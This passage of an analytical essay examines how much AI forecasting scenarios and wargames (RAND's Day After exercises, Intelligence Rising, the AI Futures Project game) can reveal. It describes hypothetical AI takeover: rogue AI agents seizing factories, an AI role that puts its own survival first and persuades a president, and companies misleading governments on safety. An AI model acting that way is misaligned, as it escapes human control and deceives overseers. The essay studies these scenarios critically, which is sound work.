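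Expressing the comparison as a pace works for revenue or test scores, which nearly always rise, but not for decisions, which may never be made. If China never merges its AI companies, events will have departed from the scenario rather than fallen behind it, and the later developments that depend on the merger won't happen.

### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If each step is 80 per cent likely, the chance is about 11 per cent. The steps would have to average about 93 per cent for the whole story to have an even chance. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so a reader could find each one convincing and still be nearly certain that the whole story won't come true.

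This calculation is easy to misuse against scenarios. The steps are often correlated. If AI gets good at programming early, it probably also speeds up AI research early. Someone who estimates each step on its own and then multiplies will usually get too low an answer. The result also applies only to that exact story, not to its ending. An AI could take over without Chinese spies stealing a model in February 2027 or a committee voting 6–4. If 30 different stories each have a 1 per cent chance and all end in a takeover, then a takeover is at least 30 per cent likely.

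Choosing the most likely next step every time does not produce a typical future either. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the example of a picture in which each dot has a 51 per cent chance of being black and is otherwise white. The most likely single picture is entirely black, yet nearly every picture made this way is about half white. Similarly, no particular breakthrough in AI is likely in any particular month, so a writer who always chose the most likely event would never include one, although some breakthrough will probably come. One of the scenario's writers replied that the group had noticed this and had mixed likely steps with enough surprises to make the whole scenario plausible.

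Scenario dates have a related problem, because a step can run over its expected length by much more than it can fall short of it. Suppose each of five steps has a 60 per cent chance of taking six months, a 20 per cent chance of taking four and a 20 per cent chance of taking 18. A story that gives every step its most likely length lasts 30 months, but the average total is 40. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Events have moved more slowly than the scenario, which is roughly what they should have expected.

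### How stories change judgements of probability

Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely, but it often makes it more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice at university. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

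Some critics say that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer is reasonable. That explanation doesn't work for another experiment in the same paper, which Tversky and Kahneman ran on 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. Neither group saw the other's question. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

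The invasion gave forecasters a reason to expect the suspension, and a scenario likewise gives readers a reason to expect each step. These reasons aren't always misleading. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. Forecasters who saw only the suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of an invasion of Poland. Similarly, readers of *AI 2027* who had never thought of a way for AI to gain power may be right to raise their estimate of a takeover. But they would be wrong to rate a takeover by the scenario's particular route as more likely than a takeover by any route.

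Writing several scenarios may keep readers from fixing on one, but it can also inflate their estimates of how likely the outcomes are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they imagined how each outcome could come about, they judged it more likely, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among the "foxes", flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas and were otherwise the better forecasters in his study, because they could see how almost anything might happen.

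This matters for the sets of scenarios that governments and think tanks publish, because a reader of five well-written futures may come away thinking that each is quite likely. A simple precaution is to assign a probability to each scenario and to "none of these", with the total adding up to 100 per cent. The probability of "none of these" should usually be large.

### The nearest of many paths

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be right than a few specific predictions. He told Collier that he sees stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Writing a story can raise questions nobody had asked. While writing the 2021 essay, for example, he had to decide what chatbots would say when asked whether they had feelings. Companies later had to make the same decision.

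A story can also be useful if it is closer to what happens than the alternatives people have in mind, even if its exact sequence of events was always unlikely. In Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, AI agents arrive in 2025 because companies train language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Companies actually trained them on mathematics, programming and web research, but a reader who had prepared for agents in 2025 would still have been ready on time.

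How useful a nearly accurate scenario is depends on what the reader uses it for. *AI 2027* was a good guide to 2026 for readers who learned from it to expect AI to speed up AI research, but not for those who planned for one American company to lead its rivals by months. The length of that lead determines how long a company can pause to check whether its AI is safe before a competitor overtakes it.

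## What kind of knowledge a wargame produces

### Decisions the organiser does not control

In a wargame, the organiser sets up a situation and the players decide what to do about it, whereas the writer of a narrative scenario decides what every character does. The players usually have to decide in a hurry and without knowing everything the organiser knows. Each decision changes the situation for the other players, and nobody can rewrite an early turn to make a later one more believable.

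Suppose that six people spend an afternoon playing out a pause in AI development that the United States and China have already agreed. In the second turn, the organiser tells the American player that inspectors have noticed an unexplained rise in electricity use at a Chinese data centre. The organiser intends this as a harmless fault that the players will quickly clear up. But the American player doesn't want to accuse China, so she says nothing to Beijing and quietly tells American companies to get ready to resume training. The organiser rolls a die to see whether Chinese intelligence notices, and it does. The Chinese player, who has not cheated, concludes that the Americans are about to break the agreement and expels the inspectors. The American player takes the expulsion as proof of cheating. By the end of the afternoon both countries are racing again, although neither player wanted a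 race and the organiser hadn't planned one.

In a survey, the American could say she would keep quiet, but she would never find out what happened next. Discussions have the same limitation. Rubel does not count an event as a wargame if it produces only a record of what people said. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table".

### Problems that nobody can calculate

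Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, explains the use of games with John Hanley's scale, which ranks problems by how much about them is indeterminate. At the bottom, people know everything relevant and an engineer can work out the answer. With statistical indeterminacy, they don't know the starting conditions but do know the odds, such as the chance that a submarine is in a particular patch of ocean. With stochastic indeterminacy, they may know the starting conditions, but chance affects what happens next. Strategic indeterminacy arises when the outcome depends on the separate choices of rivals. At the top is structural indeterminacy, where people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to describe it in any of the other ways. For example, they may not know what the leaders involved believe and value, or how long those leaders will have to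 respond.

An agreement to pause AI involves most of these. Inspectors could use sales records to estimate how many chips are missing, and a modeller like Gan can calculate when cheating is advantageous, given the payoffs. But nobody can list in advance every way a president might interpret an odd electricity reading. Hanley describes wargaming as a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems. A game can include factors its designer never defined, because the players bring their own beliefs and habits.

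The knowledge a wargame produces is weakly structured too. Rubel calls it "indicative", meaning that a game can at best indicate what could happen and how one event might cause another. It is also conditional, because someone still has to judge whether the same connection would hold outside the game. The invented run indicates that preparing quietly for an agreement to fail can make it fail, but not how often this would happen. A treaty drafter could still use the result, perhaps by requiring each side to raise anomalies with the other before acting on them.

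Players sometimes learn things that need much less interpretation. In one homeland security game, a state's emergency agency discovered an existing requirement to request federal disaster help formally rather than expect it to arrive. Games about military communications are another exception. The war is simulated, but the players really pass orders between rooms, so researchers can treat their delays and misunderstandings as experimental data.

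### Game artifacts

A game artifact is a result caused by a flaw or quirk of the game rather than by the situation the game represents. An umpire might look up a battle in the wrong table, or a computer display might show an enemy ship far from its true position. Rubel warns against excusing such errors as the "fog of war", the confusion commanders face in real battles. Designers can deliberately build that confusion into a game, but an accidental error does not represent anything.

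Players can also produce artifacts. If the organisers keep the game on course by forbidding the opposing team from doing something reasonable, the team may become cynical and stop trying. Even committed players tend to take more risks than they would in life, because nobody dies and the game ends at a set time. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost amphibious ships after leaving them in exposed positions, whereas real commanders would have had to answer to furious subordinates. In the invented run, the American player had no intelligence staff to suggest an innocent explanation for the electricity, and neither player had to live with the consequences of the race they started.

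Dice create a different problem, because organisers run most games only once and a few unlikely rolls can decide the result. During a board game at the Naval War College, a small fleet crushed a larger one after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which has odds of about three in ten thousand. A player on the losing side complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Over a thousand runs, such results would hardly matter. The collapse in the invented run also depended on a die. If the organiser needed a six for Chinese intelligence to notice the preparations, the Chinese player would have had no reason to expel anyone five times out of six.

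What an analyst can learn from an outcome also depends on how the game is adjudicated. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, the rules determine every result, so if they represent reality well, an analyst can trace the outcome back to its causes. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide what happens. They may need the players to reach a certain situation by a certain time, and they then work backwards to choose events that would produce it. Such a game can reveal a flaw in a plan but cannot show who would win. If a facilitator decides how fast AI research advances, the date superintelligence arrives in the game is the facilitator's estimate.

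Rubel saw a serious case of this at the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000. The players were testing whether networked computers would let commanders act faster at the brink of war. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively, which allowed the commanders to strike first and win decisively. The official report praised the speed the networks had made possible, although real political leaders might not have approved the strike so quickly.

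A simplification can be harmless for one purpose and misleading for another. Heath (2023) warns in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* against reusing games about combat near Taiwan to study how to prevent a war there, because political questions require different information.

Organisers also can't remove artifacts by counting how often something happens across games. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they came up. Many of the same senior experts attended game after game, so one person with a fixed opinion could supply the same "finding" several times. He also imagines two games in which ships of the same type sink. In one, they sink because they are vulnerable. In the other, the umpires sink them to see how the players handle damage reports. Rubel therefore advises piecing together the findings from different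 games and ignoring how often each one comes up.

That advice is probably too strict. According to War on the Rocks, American games about Vietnam in the 1960s kept giving similar results even when the players, design and circumstances changed. The first, in 1962, suggested that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time". A flaw in one game's rules cannot explain a result that recurs under different rules, but an assumption shared by all the organisers could.

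People also dismiss genuine results as artifacts, or ignore them. When the Japanese navy gamed its attack on Midway in 1942, a lucky roll let high-flying American bombers sink a carrier, and the umpires put it back in play. Rubel thinks the umpires were right, because such bombers rarely hit ships, though historians often cite the decision as arrogance. He thinks the planners' mistake was failing to act when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was raiding the island. Because the plan relied on surprise and they had no time to write another, they did not even add more search flights. Rubel recommends having people with no stake in the plan analyse the game.

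### The dispute at RAND

RAND had early evidence of how much a game's results depend on who designs and plays it. In the early 1950s, its mathematicians and its social scientists built rival Cold War games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back.

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones at RAND argued in internal drafts about the value of crisis games, in which players act as governments in a confrontation. RAND later published the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). Levine had played in RAND's crisis games himself, according to a 1964 RAND memorandum.

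Levine objected that playing through a plausible crisis could make it seem probable, because the players have experienced that crisis and none of the alternatives. He also called the material of these games "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", because the crises departed a long way from current events and the players differed from the leaders they represented. In his view, the resulting biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses. Finally, he warned that if the wording of a result lets someone read it as a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be ...".

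All of this applies to the invented run. The six players will probably remember the collapse for years, and may come to think of inspections as the weak point of any agreement. Yet an agreement that would fail in only one game out of ten could still fail in the only game an organiser runs. If the organiser reports that "ambiguous inspection data led to the breakdown of the agreement", a busy official may take that as a finding about treaties.

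Schelling defended wargames on the grounds that separate groups can do things a single analyst cannot. He defined a game as having at least two centres of decision, none of which can see all of the others' planning or information. He argued that only this arrangement can produce real misunderstandings, bargaining and intimidation. A single analyst who writes both sides of a crisis knows what each side means, so never truly misreads either.

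A game can also test whether something is obvious. Schelling compared this to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else. In the same way, the organiser of the invented run thought the electricity reading was obviously harmless and needed other people to find out that this wasn't obvious.

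Schelling later made a more general argument in *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987). He listed several advantages of games, such as motivating people and letting them try policies they would not yet propose seriously, but conceded that ordinary analysis could, in principle, produce any insight gained from these advantages. He argued that games differ from analysis because of what he called an impossibility theorem, which holds that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

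Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by suggesting that a game start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He wrote that the disputes between Israel and the Arab states and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still exist in 1970, and they did. He did not claim that such games were perfect, but he knew of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war. His defence is weaker for games about AI, because the equipment is the most uncertain part of the scenario and may change what governments are arguing about.

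Levine and Schelling were partly defending different claims. Levine's warnings about probability and policy conclusions are compatible with Schelling's view that games reveal unexpected possibilities. They did disagree about whether games are a good source of hypotheses, and Schelling has the better case there, because an idea from an unreliable source can still be worth testing. If the invented run leads a treaty drafter to ask how each side would interpret the other's precautions, that question is worth investigating even though the American player was not a president.

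But the impossibility theorem shows only that a planner needs other people's ideas, and a critical colleague might supply those with less effort than a game. The argument about separate centres of decision is a stronger reason to use games, because a colleague who has read the whole plan is not going to misunderstand it the way a player might. Players also share blind spots, so a game played by six researchers from the same field may never reveal what would not occur to any of them.

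### Wargames as experiments

In a 1996 book chapter, Edward Parson, who works mainly on environmental policy and negotiation, considered four purposes for games and judged them least suited to experimentation. A complex game about a new problem has too many variables to hold constant, and organisers can rarely repeat it often enough, though simple negotiation exercises are easier to control. He also doubted that games could teach decision makers the essence of a policy problem, because the designers would have to understand that essence correctly and know that it matters more in practice than what the decision makers understand better.

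He was more hopeful about using games to combine technical knowledge with politics and economics, but few people had tried it. He thought existing games were useful mostly for prompting new ideas. For that, players must be free to criticise the design, which experimental subjects normally are not, and they must discuss the game afterwards. After the invented run, for example, a former diplomat might say that Washington would have asked Beijing about the electricity through a private channel. The group could then discuss whether such a channel would still work in a crisis.

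Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, are more optimistic about games as a research method. They argue that games have more ecological validity than other methods, meaning that players behave more as they would in real life. Players are immersed in the game, interact with each other and face the consequences of their decisions, and elite players resemble real decision makers more closely than the usual survey sample does. They recommend using games to explain why outcomes occur and advise against using them to predict outcomes.

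Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, replies that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not realistic enough, and that it is a leap to assume players behave like leaders who face the deaths of millions. Tecott also sees a tension in the advice not to predict. If a game shows what causes a behaviour, it should help people judge how likely that behaviour is when the cause is present. She suggests that repeating a well-designed experiment several times could do this.

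Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, make the fullest case for such experiments. They accept that a single game can explore a problem, but say it cannot show what caused the result, because there is nothing to compare it with. To test whether hypersonic missiles make nuclear war more likely, researchers would run one set of games with the missiles and another without them, keeping everything else the same. They would assign players to the two sets at random and publish the rules so that others could repeat the experiment. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes an earlier crisis game that RAND designed so that researchers could change key variables and run it again.

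Goldblum and Reddie helped build a game called SIGNAL on these principles. Researchers change the players' starting cards to control which weapons they have. The team used the game to study low-yield nuclear weapons, which strategists disagreed about and for which there were almost no real data. They found some support for the theory that these weapons make nuclear use more likely, and that players use them in place of larger ones.

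An organiser could study the invented run this way by adding a hotline for questions about inspections to half of the games. Suppose the agreement collapses in 12 of 20 games without the hotline and in 6 of 20 with it. Even if the hotline made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large or larger about one time in nine. The experiment would also need 240 people, with six new players in each game.

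Repeating a game reduces the influence of luck, but not of a distortion that every game shares. If the American player never has an intelligence staff, all 40 games will exaggerate how alarming the electricity reading is. The experiment might correctly measure how a hotline affects badly advised presidents. That result could be useful, but judging how well it applies to real governments requires evidence from outside the game.

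### Explaining a single run

Banks (2025), in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, objects that the experimental standard disqualifies most wargames and cannot explain the method's successes. Banks, the academic director of the Wargaming Network at King's College London, argues that researchers can also do legitimate scientific work by explaining why a particular case turned out as it did, by identifying a causal mechanism (how several factors combine to produce an outcome), or by organising scattered facts into a framework or classification.

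An analyst explaining the single case in the invented run would trace what each player knew at each turn. The Chinese player might say afterwards that he would have kept the inspectors if the American had told him about the electricity. That would suggest that her silence mattered more than the reading itself. The mechanism would be that a hidden precaution looks like preparation for cheating. This mechanism seems to need an ambiguous warning, a reason not to mention it and a leak. The die roll caused the leak, so the analyst could not attribute it to the players. To build a framework, the analyst might list the kinds of warning that inspections can produce and who would see each one.

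Banks warns that one game cannot serve all of these aims coherently. In his view, a game meant to reveal a mechanism should use a scenario in which the expected factors are strong, and it needs expert adjudicators. A game that compares strategies needs a typical scenario and rigid rules.

Banks's main point is sound. An engineer can learn why one bridge fell without watching a hundred others fall. But the bridge was real, and even a perfect explanation of the invented run would only explain why an agreement collapsed in a game. Banks himself says that the benefits of these approaches are more theoretical than empirical. Finding a mechanism in a game is a reason to look for it in past disputes over inspections.

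Explaining one run also requires a good record of it, which often doesn't exist. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote the 2022 article with Lin-Greenberg and Pauly, told the Hoover Institution that the Defense Department does not generally publish its game data as academics do. In the archives, she usually finds detailed records only for games that had a stenographer on the control team. Without such a record of the invented run, an analyst would see only that China expelled the inspectors and a race followed, and could easily conclude that China had been cheating.

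## What wargames about AI have found

Poor records are a problem for wargames about AI too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings about Intelligence Rising on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, but the facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of them and written reports for clients after about a quarter. Otherwise the facilitators relied on memory, in some cases of games played almost four years earlier.

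### How Intelligence Rising works

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of a free-form role-play that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. Since 2019 it has had four teams. Two play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Google or Baidu. A session usually has 8 to 12 players. It takes about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Cambridge research centre that helped create the game.

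Each turn, the teams choose their moves without knowing each other's, and the facilitator resolves all the moves at once. A team gets two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides where to put its AI research effort. It may keep either choice secret. The game tracks four resources (soft power, hard power, cyber power and money), which the facilitator uses to decide whether an action succeeds.

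Research follows a technology tree, a chart of possible advances that the designers drew up beforehand. The version used for these findings has two lanes, one for AIs that understand language and the world, and one for AIs that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. The designers also listed "concerns", harmful side effects of AI that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

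The facilitator improvises the rest, deciding, for example, what happens when a government nationalises a company and how safe an advanced AI turns out to be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators handled such cases differently.

Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. All three helped create the game and write the paper. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of these games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The three separately listed their answers to questions about what they had learned, then grouped the answers in a session led by Saeri. Making separate lists kept one person's memory from prompting another's, but the lists were not independent, because the three had been exchanging lessons from their games for years.

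### Rules, facilitators or players

The games repeatedly produced races, espionage and rival blocs, and cooperation was hard to achieve. Each pattern could come from the rules, the facilitators or the players, and only a pattern that comes from the players is evidence of how people behave.

The technology companies generally raced each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) highlighted that they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The rules explain much of the racing, because every team allocates research every turn and gains new capabilities from it through the technology tree. The companies' misleading statements to governments are more interesting, because no rule requires them.

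In most games, the companies also advanced faster than governments could plan for, and the governments' policies were mostly late and unimaginative. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The design therefore determined what would happen if governments were passive, but the players could have acted early and mostly chose not to. Their choices may be weak evidence about real governments, because two or three people with two policy actions a turn have to ignore most problems. A real government has thousands of officials working at once, even if they are slow.

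The rules encourage espionage by making cyber power one of only four resources, which gives teams a reason to use it, and by allowing secret research, which gives them something to look for. The report form also asked specifically about espionage and cyber operations, which may have made facilitators more likely to remember them. Espionage may well be just as common in a real AI race, but showing that would require evidence from real cases.

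Blocs are close to inevitable in a game with two governments and two companies. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's post about a different AI game, points out that having just two states "perhaps presupposes conflict between them". India or the European Union could change sides, but neither normally has a team in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a few companies and their governments hold most of the power over AI, so adding other actors might make little difference. They still recommend a larger wargame with more actors where possible.

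Of the patterns in these games, cooperation is probably the one that the players' own choices shaped most. Teams did reach agreements, but they struggled to trust each other and often cheated. The rules don't stop players from keeping their promises, though they do make cooperation harder, because teams move simultaneously and can act in secret, and a government that spends one policy action on a treaty has only one left for everything else.

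In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic. It probably also means that many players had already read about AI races and broken treaties, and some may have acted out what they had read. Of the 35 games played at least partly in person, 28 were in Britain or the United States and none was in China, so the Chinese team's behaviour may mostly reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government would act.

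Axios also reports that governments in the game that believed they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that the designers had become more worried about this over time. The core rules stayed the same, so they cannot explain the growing worry. The players may have become more aggressive, or alarming news may have influenced the facilitators.

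The paper's advice to policymakers depends less on the games. For example, it warns that very few companies and governments have the power to steer AI, and supports this with facts about the market for AI chips. The warning may be correct, but a reader could draw the same conclusion from those facts without playing the game.

A rule change in 2023 could help to separate the explanations. The designers added a "policy tree" that reflects recent research on governing AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out the games that used it, which kept their sample consistent. Comparing those games with the older ones would show whether governments still fall behind when they have better policies to choose from. The comparison would be imperfect, because the newer games also took place after ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream political subject.

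### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's exercises about AGI are much simpler. In the American version, 10 to 16 people typically play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the committee on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the members discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so busy officials can take part.

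The exercises have no opposing team, and RAND writes the scenario for both turns beforehand, so the committee's first decision has little effect on what it faces next. The strongest part of Schelling's case for games was that players can misread a live opponent, which cannot happen here. The exercises are therefore a poor guide to how a crisis would unfold, but RAND researcher Rich Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Notetakers record the questions participants needed to answer, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans (which RAND calls playbooks) that should already have existed.

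*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to pre-empt further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in an international coalition, and if a rogue AI was, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflict, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking it for help. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world and taking over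 factories.

All four groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines, and doubted that the government had one. They also all wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI. One group realised that such an AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks used to organise the response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but could not agree on whether citizens should destroy dangerous robots.

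These lists are the best-supported results of RAND's exercises, because people can check the items without relying on the exercise. For example, an official can find out whether anyone has the legal authority and the technical means to switch off a city's driverless cars. It also doesn't matter how many groups raised an item, so the point about compromised networks is no weaker for having come up in only one of four runs.

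The lists cannot establish which capabilities should take priority. Participants asked for faster ways to identify attackers, which is unsurprising because RAND withheld the attacker's identity. They did not have to pay for anything they asked for. The notetakers also recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied, which made a long list almost certain. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, already in place. That would better test which ones help.

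*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of ten exercises with 119 participants, which shows the same difficulty with priorities. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, but they might have chosen differently if the scenario had started with the theft of an AI model, before there was any virus to detect. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and a list of capabilities does not resolve that disagreement.

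RAND Europe ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it, and the government had no company to put pressure on. Officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded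 that governments should agree on the threshold for a national crisis in advance.

Participants in Robot Insurgency, the European exercises and Two Moonshots, an exercise about a race with China, wanted the government to be able to judge an AI system's capabilities for itself. Finding this gap in different crises and with officials from different countries is more informative than finding it again in another run of the same crisis. But all of these scenarios left the government short of reliable information about an AI. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic are better evidence of the gap, because they concern a real company.

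### What participants already believed

RAND's exercises also produce policy advice, which is harder to interpret. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the committee learns that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

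Over six runs, participants' advice followed their views on how much reaching AGI first would be worth. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

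Participants could not learn from either briefing whether an advantage from AGI would last, so they had to rely largely on what they already believed. A count of their recommendations would therefore mostly reflect whom RAND had invited. If RAND gave the same facts to 12 people who expected a decisive first-mover advantage and to 12 who did not, the two groups would probably recommend different policies.

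The exercise is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Much of the disagreement is over the value of being first, which also matters in Abraham and colleagues' formal model. People who disagree about China policy could debate that value directly. RAND could also survey participants before the first briefing and after the last to find out whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

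### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's exercise has opposing players and leaves much more to the facilitator. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen people, run by a member of the team behind *AI 2027*. One person played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players could explore what people might do if the forecast were right, but they could not test it because the game assumed it.

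Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Rolling dice is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about what values the first very powerful AIs will have, but it means that how often AI takes over in the games depends partly on the odds the organisers give each set of values.

Adler also admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed easily, for example by ruling that it persuades a president to trust it. The result then partly reflects the facilitator's opinion of how persuasive AI will be.

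Some players have found game masters' improvised rulings unsatisfying. One, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted to trust that the game responded accurately to people's inventive strategies, but felt limited by the game master's "quick ad-hoc calls". The commenter had the same complaint about a similar game that lasted an hour and a half, and thought they had learned about as much from it as from the AI Futures Project's game, which took six hours or more.

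The post's author played an early version of The Endgame, in which about 40 people represent AI companies, governments, investors and the public. Teams had no budgets or other resources, so a company could release a new model simply by announcing it. The three people playing the public did little but complain for two rounds, then launched a coup against the American government, which the game never resolved. The author wants to add resources such as computing power, talent and capital, so that players know what they can do. Fixed limits would make the rulings more consistent, though someone would still have to choose them.

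The starting position can matter as much as the rulings. In games based on Plan A, the American government starts out worried about AI and competent to deal with it, while in a variant called Optimal China, the Chinese government does. One person who played both reported that the humans easily won the Plan A game and the AIs easily won Optimal China. In Optimal China, China had less computing power and influence than the United States, so it had little to offer an American government that wanted to keep developing AI. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and two games are not enough to show that the United States has to initiate a pause. But the explanation makes sense without the game, because the leading country gives up more by pausing and can therefore ask for more in return.

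Other groups have replaced the starting scenario altogether. The *AGI animals wargame*, held in Warsaw in 2025, used the same format to explore what AGI would mean for animal welfare. It had 19 players, four rounds, and a new starting scenario that its organisers described as an amateur forecast.

### What repetition adds

Running a game several times shows whether a result was a fluke, but a few runs establish less than people tend to expect. Suppose the same thing happens in four out of four independent runs. If its true rate were 40 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.4 to the fourth power, or about 2.6 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval excludes only rates that would give such a result less than 2.5 per cent of the time, so it runs from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent. In general, the lower end for n out of n runs is the nth root of 0.025.

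| Runs, all with the same outcome | Lower end of the 95% interval | AI exercises with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | European exercises |
| 4 | 40% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | 54% | Two Moonshots |
| 10 | 69% | Viral Uplift |
| 17 | 80% | Intelligence Rising games with a completed form |
| 43 | 92% | All the Intelligence Rising games |

Mixed results are even less informative. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed the public's reaction, which is compatible with a true rate from 7 to 93 per cent. If two of the ten or so AI Futures Project games that began with a deal went badly, the interval for the rate of bad outcomes is about 3 to 56 per cent. For Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how common a pattern was with words such as "generally" and "often", from which no interval can be calculated.

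These intervals also assume that the runs are independent, but the actual runs were not. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the earlier runs shaped the crisis that later groups faced. Of its 50 participants, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, who probably shared many ideas about AI. The Intelligence Rising games had the same three facilitators, who found most of their players by word of mouth.

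Even a modest similarity between games with the same facilitator would make the interval much wider. Suppose each of the three facilitators ran a third of the 43 games, and the results of any two games with the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction for grouped data then counts the 43 games as just under 12 independent ones. If every game had ended the same way, the lower end of the interval would fall from 92 per cent to about 73. If the facilitator completely determined the result, the games would count as only three independent observations, and the lower end would be 29 per cent. The 0.2 is invented, and nobody has published the figures needed to estimate the real correlation.

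Another reason for caution is that published reports may cover only a small share of the games. RAND says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of these simulations, while the four reports described above cover 23. Girven calls the sessions a growing "empirical base", but outsiders can use it only as far as RAND publishes the results, including those of runs where nothing interesting happened.

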